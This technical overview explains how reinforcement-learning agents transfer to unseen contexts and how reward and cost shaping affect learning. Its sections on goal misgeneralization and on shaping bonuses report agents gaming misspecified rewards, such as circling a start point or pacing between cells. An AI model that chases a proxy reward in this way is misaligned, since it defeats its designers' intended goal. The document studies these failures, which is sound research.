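# How reinforcement-learning agents handle novel situations, and how much depends on reward and cost shaping

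## What a novel situation is for a trained agent, and how transfer is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot body or a piece of software. At each time step it observes the environment, takes an action and receives a numerical score, the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is the policy, now usually a neural network, and training changes the network so that the policy collects more reward. Agents trained this way have played StarCraft II, raced simulated cars and steered balloons through the stratosphere. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, lists such successes but notes that these agents typically do not transfer even to settings slightly different from the ones they trained in.

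The agent is scored only in situations that come up during training. Its behavior in other situations is a by-product, which designers influence indirectly by writing the reward, adding penalties, and choosing and ordering the training environments.

### One maze

In a simple example, an agent moves up, down, left or right through a grid maze from a starting square to a goal square. It receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 for every other move. An episode is one run, which ends at the goal or at a time limit, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most methods discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, so the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, an agent that reaches the goal on its tenth move gets a return of 0.9⁹, about 0.39, and one that reaches it on its twentieth move gets about 0.14. Without discounting, both get 1, so the return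 does not favour the shorter route.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes this set-up mathematically. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every current state and action. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. In the maze, the state is the square where the agent stands, since the walls and the goal never move. Often the agent sees less than the full state, perhaps only the few squares around it, and may need memory because two corridors can look alike.

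In this one maze, a fixed sequence of moves earns the maximum return, so an agent that has memorised the sequence scores as well as one that can find its way. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that standard benchmarks such as the Atari games scored a policy on the same environment it had trained in. For a long time, therefore, the field's usual tests could not distinguish these two kinds of agent. Policies that did well on them performed badly on slightly adjusted versions, and often failed when only the random seed changed.

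### What can be new

A contextual MDP defines a family of environments, such as a set of mazes, so that we can say which ones an agent has not seen. A context c specifies one environment in the family. It can be a level number, a random seed, a wall layout or a friction coefficient. The environment draws c at the start of each episode and keeps it until the episode ends. In the version Kirk and colleagues use, the reward function, the transition function, the distribution of starting states and the observation function (which turns the underlying state into what the agent sees) all take c as an input, while the set of actions stays the same. A new environment can therefore differ in any of these four components. In their survey, Kirk and colleagues checked which of the four vary in 55 environments that researchers use, or could use, to test generalization.

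| What the context changes | In the maze | Environments that vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | another starting square, or walls in other places | 42 (76%) |
| Observations | walls in another colour, or a tilted camera | 29 (53%) |
| Reward | a different square pays | 20 (36%) |
| Dynamics | a slippery floor, so that some moves slide two squares | 19 (35%) |

Most environments vary several things at once, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Only one of the 55 varies the dynamics alone, and none varies the reward alone, largely because new layouts and colours are easier to program.

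Moving the goal in a maze can change either the starting state or the reward function. If the goal is a visible object, such as a piece of cheese, only the starting state changes, and "go to the cheese" remains the right policy. If the goal is an unmarked square, the reward function changes, and no single policy can do well in every maze without information about which square is rewarded. Biedenkapp gives a simpler version of the problem, in which the context is a hidden bit, the action is a bit, and the reward is 1 when the two differ. The same observation then calls for opposite actions in the two contexts. If the hidden bit is a fair coin flip, every policy without access to it averages a reward of one half, however long it is trained. Some poor performance in new situations comes from missing information of this kind, not from a fault in the learning algorithm.

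Changes in dynamics can require equally conflicting behavior. A benchmark in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) includes a factor that flips the effect of the agent's actions, as if "left" in the maze now meant right. A policy that fits one setting is then typically wrong for the other, so it matters a good deal whether the policy receives the context as an input. Biedenkapp calls policies that do context-aware and those that don't context-oblivious. Test set-ups differ in whether they provide the context. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025), which uses a single policy to race unseen vehicles, the context is available to the learner during training but not to the policy at test time.

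Biedenkapp emphasizes a limit of the formalism, which is that c cannot change during an episode. A delivery robot that steps off the pavement to let a pedestrian pass meets new friction mid-trip, and its own actions drain its battery. A designer can always move such quantities from the context into the state, but then comparing training contexts with test contexts no longer isolates them, and the usual measurements miss novelty that arises within an episode.

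### How far from the training contexts

The mildest kind of novelty is a new situation generated by the same process as the training situations. Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games, tests this with levels that a program generates from random seeds. Under its standard protocol, the agent trains on a fixed set of 200 levels for 25 million steps and then plays levels from the full range of seeds. The unseen levels are in-distribution because the same process produced the training levels. Out-of-distribution contexts come from a different process. The standard example is a policy that learns in a simulator and then runs on a physical robot.

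When the context is only a seed, an experimenter can decide how many levels to train on and little else. Named parameters allow finer distinctions, and Kirk and colleagues illustrate them with two, friction and gravity. During training, friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. The two never drop together. Three kinds of test follow:

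- Interpolation. Friction 0.5 with gravity 1 lies within what the agent has met.
- Combinatorial interpolation. Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 combines two values that the agent has met separately, in a pairing it has never met.
- Extrapolation. Friction 0.2, or 1.1, lies outside the training range altogether.

(The survey also describes the second kind geometrically, as the points inside the convex hull of the training contexts. Its own example does not satisfy that description. The hull of the two training lines is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, and 0.5 with 0.5 falls outside it. The "familiar values, unfamiliar pairing" definition is the one that fits the examples, and it is also the more useful one.)

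A new combination of familiar values is still out-of-distribution, so that label is a poor guide to how hard a test is. Kirk and colleagues roughly rank the kinds of test by difficulty. Interpolation along a factor with a natural order, such as friction or the number of enemies, should be easiest. Next is interpolation involving unordered factors, such as colour schemes, where interpolation can only mean new combinations. Extrapolation along an ordered factor is harder, and extrapolation to an unordered value that never occurred in training is hardest. In 2021 they judged that standard methods would probably fail at extrapolation, because nothing in training makes the policy likely to be right about values it has never encountered. They thought extrapolation would require built-in assumptions, transfer from related environments or some learning in the new environment.

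The training contexts are also a design choice. Domain randomization draws them at random from a fixed range, while a curriculum is a rule for which contexts the agent trains on and when. Both affect the range of contexts the agent has seen, so the same test maze can fall inside that range for one agent (interpolation) and outside it for another (extrapolation).

A careful evaluation reports the kinds of novelty separately. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks*, for example, uses three sets of 20 contexts, one for training, one for testing inside the parameter ranges and one for testing outside them. It runs the trained agent for ten episodes in every context and reports a separate average return for each set. It repeats the whole procedure with ten random seeds, because training runs that differ only in their seed can produce quite different policies.

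### At once, or after practice

An agent in an unseen maze might have to perform immediately, or it might have some time to learn the maze first.

The first is zero-shot transfer, in which the policy enters the unseen contexts with no data from them beforehand and no further training once there. Kirk and colleagues give two practical reasons for caring about this case. Current deep reinforcement learning often needs too much data, or is too unsafe, to learn during deployment. Engineers may also want to verify or audit a policy that controls something dangerous, a resource-intensive process that they would have to repeat after every update.

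Adaptation is improvement within the new situation. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of an agent that learns how to learn mazes, so that after a few trial runs in a new maze it can reliably find the exit. The algorithm collects a few episodes in the new task and updates the network using the rewards the agent earned in them. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates few-shot problems, where the agent has a handful of episodes to adapt, from many-shot problems, where it may need thousands or more.

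The two notions overlap, which causes confusion. Suppose a policy with memory walks into a dead end in a new maze, turns back and does not go in again. It has adapted to the maze, although its network weights have not changed. Kirk and colleagues still count its return in that first episode as zero-shot, because the term requires only that the policy is tested one episode at a time, without training in that maze. The policy can use its memory however it likes within the episode. Two agents can therefore get the same zero-shot score even if one already had the right habits and the other worked out the maze as it went.

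### The generalization gap

Researchers usually measure how much worse an agent performs in new situations by the generalization gap, which is its average return in the training contexts minus its average return in unseen ones.

Suppose reaching the goal is now worth 10 points, undiscounted. An agent reaches it in 90% of its training mazes and 60% of unseen mazes, so it averages 9.0 and 6.0 points, a gap of 3.0. A second agent has learned nothing and moves at random. It reaches the goal 10% of the time in both sets, so it averages 1.0 in each and has a gap of 0. Judged by the gap alone, the second agent generalizes better, even though it earns only a sixth as much as the first in unseen mazes.

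The gap can also shrink without the agent getting any better in unseen mazes. If a new training method lowers the first agent's training score from 9.0 to 7.0 and leaves its score in unseen mazes at 6.0, the gap falls from 3.0 to 1.0. Researchers therefore need to report the test return alongside the gap, and Kirk and colleagues recommend treating the test return as the main figure. They still consider the gap useful as a secondary figure. Someone who must deploy an agent where no test is possible might prefer one that scores 6.0 in training and 5.8 in unseen mazes to the one that scores 9.0 and 6.0, because its training score better predicts how it will do in a new maze.

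Both numbers rely on the unseen mazes being about as hard as the training mazes. If the unseen mazes are easier, the gap can vanish or turn negative even when the agent hasn't generalized. Regret partly corrects for this. It is the return that the best policy for a given context would earn there, minus what the agent earns. In the discounted maze from before, if the shortest route takes ten moves and the agent takes twenty, the regret is about 0.39 − 0.14 = 0.25. A long maze lowers both the agent's return and the best possible return, so regret doesn't count the maze's length against the agent. Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return, which is easy to find on a small grid but often impossible to find elsewhere.

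A small gap may also mean that the "unseen" contexts contained little that was new. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compared language models trained on a benchmark's training portion with reference models trained directly on its test portion. The reference models had a large advantage when both were trained by supervised fine-tuning, that is, on example answers, but almost none when both were trained by reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that the test items probably repeat the structure of the training items, and that being unseen is too weak a criterion. But models that had learned something general would also show a near-zero gap, and only a test with deliberately different items could distinguish between the two explanations.

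### Shaped rewards and shaped costs

A reward that arrives only at the goal is clean but uninformative. An untrained agent may wander for thousands of moves before it earns anything at all, and until then it has nothing to learn from. Reward shaping is the common fix. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) describes it as supplementing the original reward with further incentives or penalties that make the problem easier to learn. In the maze, the designer might add 0.1 for every move that brings the agent closer to the goal in a straight line. Early learning speeds up. The bonus also pays the agent for walking into a dead end that happens to point the right way, and it is a fair question what habits that leaves behind. (One special form of bonus, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policies of the training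 problem unchanged, as *Policy invariance under reward transformations* showed.)

Cost shaping does the same with penalties. Control engineers tend to use this term because they minimize a cost, whereas computer scientists maximize a reward. Typical penalties are for energy use, instability or breaking a constraint. *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues, 2022) applies cost shaping to a cart that has to swing a hinged pole upright and keep it there. The ordinary cost penalizes distance from the upright position and motor effort. The reshaped cost adds the step-to-step change in an energy-like function that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. A movement towards balance then lowers the cost immediately, instead of bringing a benefit only many steps later. With the reshaped cost and a starting point from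 simulation, a single ten-second run on the real cart gave the learner enough data for a robust swing-up.

The distinction between reward shaping and cost shaping is loose. The 2024 overview counts penalties as reward shaping, and a penalty of 0.01 per move in the maze is calculated the same way under either name.

Shaping complicates the measurement of transfer because it creates two returns, one with the extra terms and one without. An agent that collects approach bonuses but never reaches the goal has a respectable shaped return and a task return of 0, so comparisons between differently shaped agents only make sense on the task reward. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar separation explicit. The agent optimizes its policy on a small set of training environments, while the actual objective is the undiscounted reward in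 unseen ones. In a zero-shot test, the extra terms have no direct effect, because the policy has stopped learning and does not receive rewards unless the designer feeds them back as an input. Shaping can therefore affect behaviour in a new maze only through what the policy learned during training.

### Failing to act sensibly, and acting well towards the wrong end

Suppose the goal is in the top right corner of every training maze but somewhere else in the test mazes. One agent gets stuck against a wall at the first unfamiliar junction. Another navigates all the way to the top right corner, bypassing the goal if it is off the route. Both score 0 and have the same generalization gap.

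Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the first a capability generalization failure and the second goal misgeneralization. They produced the second in mazes much like these and in a coin-collecting game. Under their formal definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent's reward in the new environment is low and its path is more probable if it is optimizing some reward function than if it is following a rule that optimizes nothing. The agent jammed against the wall fails the second condition. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives a more general definition that does not depend on reinforcement learning. The model must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, and its behaviour there must be consistent with some other goal that also fitted the training data.

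The distinction matters in practice because fixing one failure can worsen the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of how the world responds to actions and a learned model of what is rewarding. Improving the world model will probably reduce incompetent behaviour in new situations, but if the reward model is biased, it also makes the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong thing.

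The formal definition is hard to apply. Langosco and colleagues computed the two probabilities only in a small grid world. One natural way to define them requires training a new agent for every candidate reward function, which they call intractable in practice. For the larger games, they watched where the agent went and proposed a goal that would explain it. They counted how often the agent died or got stuck separately from how often it competently reached the wrong place.

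## Theory: why training leaves behaviour in new situations open

A policy's return depends only on what it does in the states it reaches. Suppose an agent has learned the shortest route through all its training mazes, and those routes leave 100 squares uncrossed. With four possible moves on each square, there are 4¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) ways to complete the policy, and all of them earn the same maximum return. Adding potential-based shaping still leaves them all optimal. In a new maze with views like those from the uncrossed squares, these policies can behave completely differently.

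Something other than the reward therefore determines which of these policies the agent learns. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting simple enough to prove what that is.

### What the learning algorithm fills in

In linear quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, and the cost is quadratic. In a simple example, the state has two coordinates, the action is added to the state, and the cost is the squared distance from a target at the origin. Training always starts at (1, 0). The best action there is (−1, 0), which reaches the target in one step, and every linear controller that takes it has the lowest possible training cost. Training doesn't determine what the controller does at (0, 1). It could respond with (0, −1), which is ideal, do nothing, or push the state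 further away.

Policy gradient, the standard method, adjusts a policy step by step in the direction that improves its score. If the controller starts at zero, every state it meets in training lies on the first axis, so no update changes its response along the second. At test time the state therefore stays at (0, 1) for the whole episode. Razin and colleagues prove that, in general, the learned controller outputs zero in any direction perpendicular to all the states it visited in training.

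A second system keeps the same algorithm and form of cost, but its state, when uncontrolled, rotates through all D coordinate directions, so training from a single starting point exposes the controller to all of them. The controller's error from unseen starting states is at most 4(D−1)²/(H+D)² of the error of a controller that does nothing there, where H is the length of the episode. For D = 5, this bound is about 10% at 20 steps and 0.6% at 100 steps. Results for randomly generated systems fall between those for the two systems, and experiments with neural-network controllers showed a similar dependence on what training had explored.

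In ordinary linear regression, gradient descent from zero picks the solution with the smallest weights, which often generalizes well. Here the smallest controller is the one that does nothing in the unseen directions, so that intuition doesn't carry over. (The proofs assume no penalty on control effort. With one, a single controller may have the lowest training cost.)

### The epistemic POMDP and the two doors

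Even a learner that fills the gaps sensibly can settle on a strategy that is best in every training situation but worse than an alternative in new ones. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that feeds otters in zoos. The robot can find the otters by reading a map, which works perfectly in every training zoo, or by peeking through windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. Training favours the map, but if the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps, peeking would work better in new zoos.

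The robot has seen too few maps to know how to read a new one, so the otters' location is in effect hidden from it, even though the map contains all the information needed. Ghosh and colleagues model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent sees only part of the state. Let D be the agent's training experience and P(M | D) the probability, given that experience, that M is the true environment, including its unseen levels. Each episode draws an M from this distribution without revealing it to the agent. They call the result the epistemic POMDP, because the environment is hidden only by the agent's own ignorance. If the prior behind P(M | D) is correct, a policy's expected return at test time equals its expected return in this POMDP.

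In one example, each level has two doors and a sign that identifies the correct one. The agent can read every sign it saw in training, but for a new sign its experience supports only a 60% chance that the left door is correct and a 40% chance that the right-hand door is. If it picks the wrong door, it loses 1 point and stays where it was. It has up to 20 attempts, with no discounting.

| Policy | Succeeds at first attempt | Succeeds within two | Average wrong attempts |
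|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeat the first choice (left) | 60% | 60% | 8 |
| Choose at random every time, left with 55% | 51% | 76% | 0.98 |
| Try left, then switch | 60% | 100% | 0.4 |

In the training levels the first choice is always right, so a policy that would repeat a failed choice earns the same return as one that would switch, and training does not select between them. Many algorithms will produce the policy that repeats. In a fully observed problem, some deterministic policy without memory is always optimal, and such a policy must repeat its choice whenever a failure leaves the observation unchanged. If the agent had only one attempt, as in ordinary image classification, always choosing left would be optimal.

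The 55% in the second row comes from the rule that, for this kind of task, the best policy without memory tries each option in proportion to the square root of its probability of being right. Ghosh and colleagues tested the same structure with pictures of clothing, where the agent had to keep guessing a picture's label until it was right. They trained it on 10,000 images with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. On new images, it either guessed right at once or repeated the same wrong label until time ran out. Two variants performed as well as it did in training but better on new images. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the labels by elimination.

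Acting optimally in most of the possible environments isn't enough either. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of the environments that fit the training data and loses 200 in the rest, while the alternative earns 0. Always taking the action is optimal with 99% probability, but it averages −1.01 points per step, twice the loss of choosing at random. The best policy may take an action that isn't optimal in any environment. Suppose one action earns 1 point or loses 2 with equal probability, depending on the environment, and a second earns 1 where the first loses 2, and vice versa. A policy that can't tell the environments apart should choose a third action that earns 0. An agent that could see its rewards should instead try one of the risky actions once, losing half a point on average, and then use the result to earn 1 point on every later step.

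Adding randomness to the policy, a common remedy, helps only if the randomness is in the right places. Ghosh and colleagues consider a tree of left-right choices with the goal at the far left or the far right. A good policy without memory picks a side at random at the top and then keeps going that way, so it reaches the goal half the time. If it also turns the wrong way 10% of the time at every lower level, it succeeds at most 19% of the time in a tree ten levels deep, and under 0.3% of the time in one fifty levels deep.

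This matters less when one policy is best in every environment that fits the training data, because the agent then doesn't need to find out which environment it is in. It also matters less for agents with memory that train on large task families, since they can learn to test what works and switch behaviour. Such agents are the usual subject of meta-reinforcement learning, but *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that meta-reinforcement learning assumes many real environments, whereas the epistemic POMDP assumes one real environment and an agent that doesn't know which it is. Meta-reinforcement learning methods therefore need modification before they apply to the epistemic POMDP.

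### How similar the environments have to be

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) show in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* that whether this problem disappears in similar environments depends heavily on what "similar" means. They consider environments with the same states and actions, episodes of H steps and returns between 0 and 1. The reward for any action in any state differs by at most ξᵣ between any two environments, and the transition probabilities differ by at most ξₜ. The Simulation Lemma, a classical result, then guarantees that a policy's value differs between environments by at most H(ξᵣ + ξₜ). If episodes last 100 steps, rewards differ by at most 0.0001 at each step and transitions are identical, the bound is 0.01, so a policy trained in one environment works almost as well in the others.

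The guarantee becomes useless once the differences reach the order of 1/H, since they can then add up over an episode to as much as the return. Malik and colleagues prove that the problem can also become intractable at that point, even under a condition they call Weak Proximity, in which rewards and transitions are close in the above sense and a single policy is near-optimal from the starting state in every environment. In their hard case, this policy is exactly optimal, the transitions are deterministic and identical across environments, each environment is easy to solve by itself, and the learner may query a simulator at any state. Finding a policy within 1/4 of the best linear one can still take a number of queries that grows like the smaller of |A|ᴴ and 2ᵈ, where |A| is the number of actions and d the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions, 50 steps and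 at least 50 features, that is about 10¹⁵ queries.

The proof uses a tree with |A|ᴴ paths. Small reward differences along these paths are enough to hide the policy that works in every environment, and solving individual environments doesn't reveal it. A few practice runs in the new environment don't remove the difficulty, because an agent that could use its training to solve a new environment substantially faster than from scratch must have already needed an exponential amount of training.

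Their positive result requires Strong Proximity, in which the shared policy is near-optimal from every state, not only the starting state. If the environments also share deterministic transitions, a simple algorithm works however much the rewards differ. At each step, it samples many environments, estimates how good each action would be in each one, and takes the action with the best average. The number of samples is polynomial but large. For 50 steps, two actions, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about two million sampled environments per step.

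These are worst-case theorems, so they don't imply that maze or robot tasks are this hard. Malik and colleagues also call their positive result several steps removed from practice. The difference between the two conditions is still informative, because it concerns how the shared policy performs in states it would not normally reach.

### Habits that fail off the usual path

Trained policies are often bad in those states. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, imagines an office robot that fetches coffee by a direct corridor and makes copies in the printer room. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a photocopy, because on its usual routes it was only in that room when someone wanted copies.

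Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. In their main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must later choose the goal of the same colour. At first it has to use its memory of the signal. Once it has learned to take the upper path on green and the lower path on purple, its location is enough to identify the goal, and the network can stop remembering the signal. The test maze has a patch of ice that slides the agent from one path to the other. An agent that relies on location then cannot tell which goal is right.

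Formally, a representation Φ keeps some of the variables that describe a state s and drops the rest. A policy π confounds it if, for some state and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same holds for the next state. The left side is the reward in states that the policy visits. The "do" on the right means setting the retained variables by intervention, whatever the agent did before. An agent at the green goal always gets +1 under its own policy, but an agent that someone placed there could get +1 or −1. In the goal misgeneralization experiments of Langosco and colleagues, the designers built the misleading correlation into the training levels. Here the agent produces it by behaving well.

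Suau and colleagues trained agents in three small grid worlds with PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from runs of its current policy. The PPO agents' return in the altered mazes rose at first, then fell once they had committed to a path. Further training had therefore removed an ability the agents already had. DQN, which also learns from stored past experience, kept performing well when it stored 100,000 steps, but declined in the icy maze when it stored 10,000. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in that maze but not in a second one, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door. The experiments don't show how common the problem is in realistic settings.

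The 2025 paper identifies a partial remedy, which is to weight each action in a policy-gradient update by its advantage instead of its expected return Q. The advantage is Q minus V, the average return from that state. Suau proves that it equals (1 − P)(Q − Q̃), where P is the probability of this state and action among all those that the agent's representation treats as the same, and Q̃ is the average value of the others. Routine experience with P = 0.99 therefore gets a factor of 0.01, while a rare deviation keeps nearly full weight. In three simple environments, only the agents that used advantages coped with deviations. Using advantages can't be a complete remedy, since PPO ordinarily does so already and the 2023 agents formed their habits anyway. Suau also finds that batch size and the normalization of advantages change what the agent learns to ignore.

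### Newer guarantees and the assumptions behind them

Theory from 2025 and 2026 offers more positive results, but they depend on assumptions that practical systems often break. The most common assumption is that new contexts come from the same distribution as the training contexts. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on this assumption for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. It bounds the generalization gap rather than trying to find the optimal policy for every context, which earlier work had shown to be impossible in some families.

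*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same assumption for language models trained on questions with automatically checkable answers. Its bound includes a margin for new questions, which is roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of the model's compressed size to the number of training questions. For rewards between 0 and 1, a compressed size of 1,000 bits and 10,000 training questions would give a margin of about 0.19. The bound gives no guarantee for a model that trains on competition mathematics and then works on a company's accounts.

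Other results extend beyond the training distribution by assuming that the environment changes smoothly with the context. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses a linear approximation of the rewards and dynamics near a training context to generate artificial experience for neighbouring contexts. This approximation is reasonable when a pole is slightly heavier, but it fails when the controls are reversed, as in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, because the average of the two correct responses is useless in both settings. That paper's method infers the setting from the last few moves and their effects, and it outperformed domain randomization by 58% on average in unseen contexts.

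This kind of inference needs informative experience. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) uses a short record of exploration in the new environment, and its guarantee assumes that the states and actions at the start of a test also occurred in training. A robot on an unfamiliar surface may have no such record and may start with states and actions that did not occur in training.

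The epistemic POMDP requires a correct prior over environments, which nobody can write down for a realistic task. Ghosh and colleagues approximated it with four policies trained on overlapping samples of the training levels and a penalty for disagreement. This beat PPO in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth, though they call the approximation crude. A designer without a prior can instead minimize the largest regret over all contexts, an approach with its own theorems. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) applies the epistemic POMDP framework to learning from recorded data, where the agent can't run experiments before deployment and has to resolve its uncertainty afterwards. Testing at that stage is risky. The agent at the two doors loses 1 point for a wrong guess and gets another try, but a drone that has to find out in flight whether its controls are reversed may not get one.

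## Theory: what reward and cost shaping can change

Extra reward terms can change which policies are best in the training problem. Even when they don't, they can affect which of the best policies the agent learns and how quickly it learns. The first effect is well understood in theory, but the other two are much less so.

### Terms that cancel over an episode

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) how to add guidance without changing which policies are best. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which gives every state a number, usually a higher one nearer the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns, on top of the task reward,

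F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is 0 in any state that ends the episode. Over a whole episode, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ appears in the return twice, as +γΦ(s₁) when the agent arrives there and as −γΦ(s₁) when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. The potentials of later states cancel in the same way, and Φ is 0 at the last state, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't control its starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank.

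Suppose an agent starts in cell 2 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. It gets a reward of 1 for entering cell 4, which ends the episode, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. The potential is Φ(s) = s/4 in cells 0 to 3 and 0 in cell 4. On the direct route, the shaped reward is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.175 for the first step and 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 for the second, so the shaped return is 0.175 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.4. The table compares this with two worse routes, and with a cruder scheme that gives a reward of 0.5 for every step to the right.

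| Route from cell 2 | Task reward only | With potential-based terms | With 0.5 per step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.85 |
| Back to 1, then to 4 | 0.729 | 0.229 | 1.95 |
| Between 2 and 3 for ever | 0 | −0.5 | 2.63 |

The direct route beats the detour by 0.171 with or without the potential-based terms. The terms also don't change the gap between routes when moves have random results, because they cancel on every path and therefore on average. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that this conclusion does not depend on the transition probabilities or the distribution of starting states.

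The invariance guarantee also holds for families of environments. If each maze has its own potential, shaping lowers every policy's average return over a set of mazes by the average of Φ(s₀), so the policies' ranking doesn't change. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) extends the argument to policies that see only part of the maze, which the original theorem did not cover. Near-optimal policies also stay equally close to optimal, so a policy whose return is 0.01 below the best is still 0.01 below it after shaping.

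Time limits are a small exception. An episode that runs out of time stops in an ordinary state whose potential isn't 0, so a remainder of γᵀΦ(s_T) is left after T steps. In the mazes that Khabibullaev and Dandekar use, with 324 steps and γ = 0.99, this remainder is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

### A bonus that pays for going round in circles

The last column of the table shows how a seemingly harmless bonus can reward the wrong behavior. An agent that paces between cells 2 and 3 collects 0.5 on every second step, for a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63. Because its steps to the left carry no penalty, its return is higher than that of an agent that goes to the goal.

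In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported on an agent that they had rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal, but not penalised for riding away from it. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* was partly a response to cases like this.

A smaller bonus may do no harm. With 0.2 per step to the right, pacing earns 1.05 and the direct route 1.28, so the direct route is again the better choice. But if the designer also raises γ to 0.99, pacing earns about 10 and the direct route 1.39. Whether such a bonus is safe depends on the details of the problem. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that for any extra term on transitions that lacks the potential-based form, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy (rescaling the whole reward by a positive constant is harmless).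 A designer who knows the environment well can still use other terms safely, but their safety is harder to judge when the agent is being trained for levels that don't exist yet.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual steps around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, and that the theorem only rules out raising the total by looping. The summary "loops earn nothing", which people sometimes give, is therefore not quite right. With Φ(s) = s/4 − 1 in the corridor, the potential is minus a quarter of the remaining distance, and one trip from cell 2 to 3 and back earns 0.095 in shaping reward. Pacing between those cells forever earns 0.5, but so does walking straight from cell 2 to the goal, which also earns the task reward.

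### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns optimal policies in the problem the agent trains on. When several policies are equally good there, it doesn't determine which one a network will learn or what that policy will do in an unseen level.

In the corridor, the direct route never enters cell 1, so a policy that would walk left from there is as good as one that would walk right, with or without shaping.

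Shaping may still help here, through exploration. An agent with Φ(s) = s/4 that strays into cell 1 during training receives 0.2 for turning back to the right and −0.25 for going further left, so it can learn what to do in cell 1 before reaching the goal. Without shaping, it would have to reach the goal first and then learn, over many episodes, how much cell 1 delays it.

If an agent stores its values in a table, potential-based shaping does not help it choose between actions in a state it has never visited, even when the potential there is exactly right. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial action values, or Q-values, include the potential. The potential adds the same amount, Φ(s), to the initial value of every action in state s, so it favours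 none of them.

What a neural network learns about visited states also affects its outputs for other states. A value network has to fit the original values without shaping, and the original values minus Φ with shaping. It can extrapolate these two functions differently even if both give the same best action in every training state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar mention a version of this problem. Their agent sees only a few squares around it, while the potential depends on its position on the full map, so the shaped values may be harder to estimate from what the agent sees. In theory, shaping could help or hurt on unseen levels.

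### The same best policy, but different learning

Potential-based shaping does not change which policies are best, so its practical value is in changing how the agent learns. The ideal potential seems to be Φ = V*, where V*(s) is the highest return obtainable from s. In the corridor, V* is 1 in cell 3, 0.9 in cell 2 and 0.81 in cell 1. With this potential, every correct move earns 0, including the task reward, while a step left from cell 2 earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, so the agent can recognize the mistake at once.

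Yet Müller and Kudenko (2025) found in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that even this potential can fail. They trained a table-based learner on a 25 × 25 grid. It soon found good routes when its action values started at 0, but it did not converge within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

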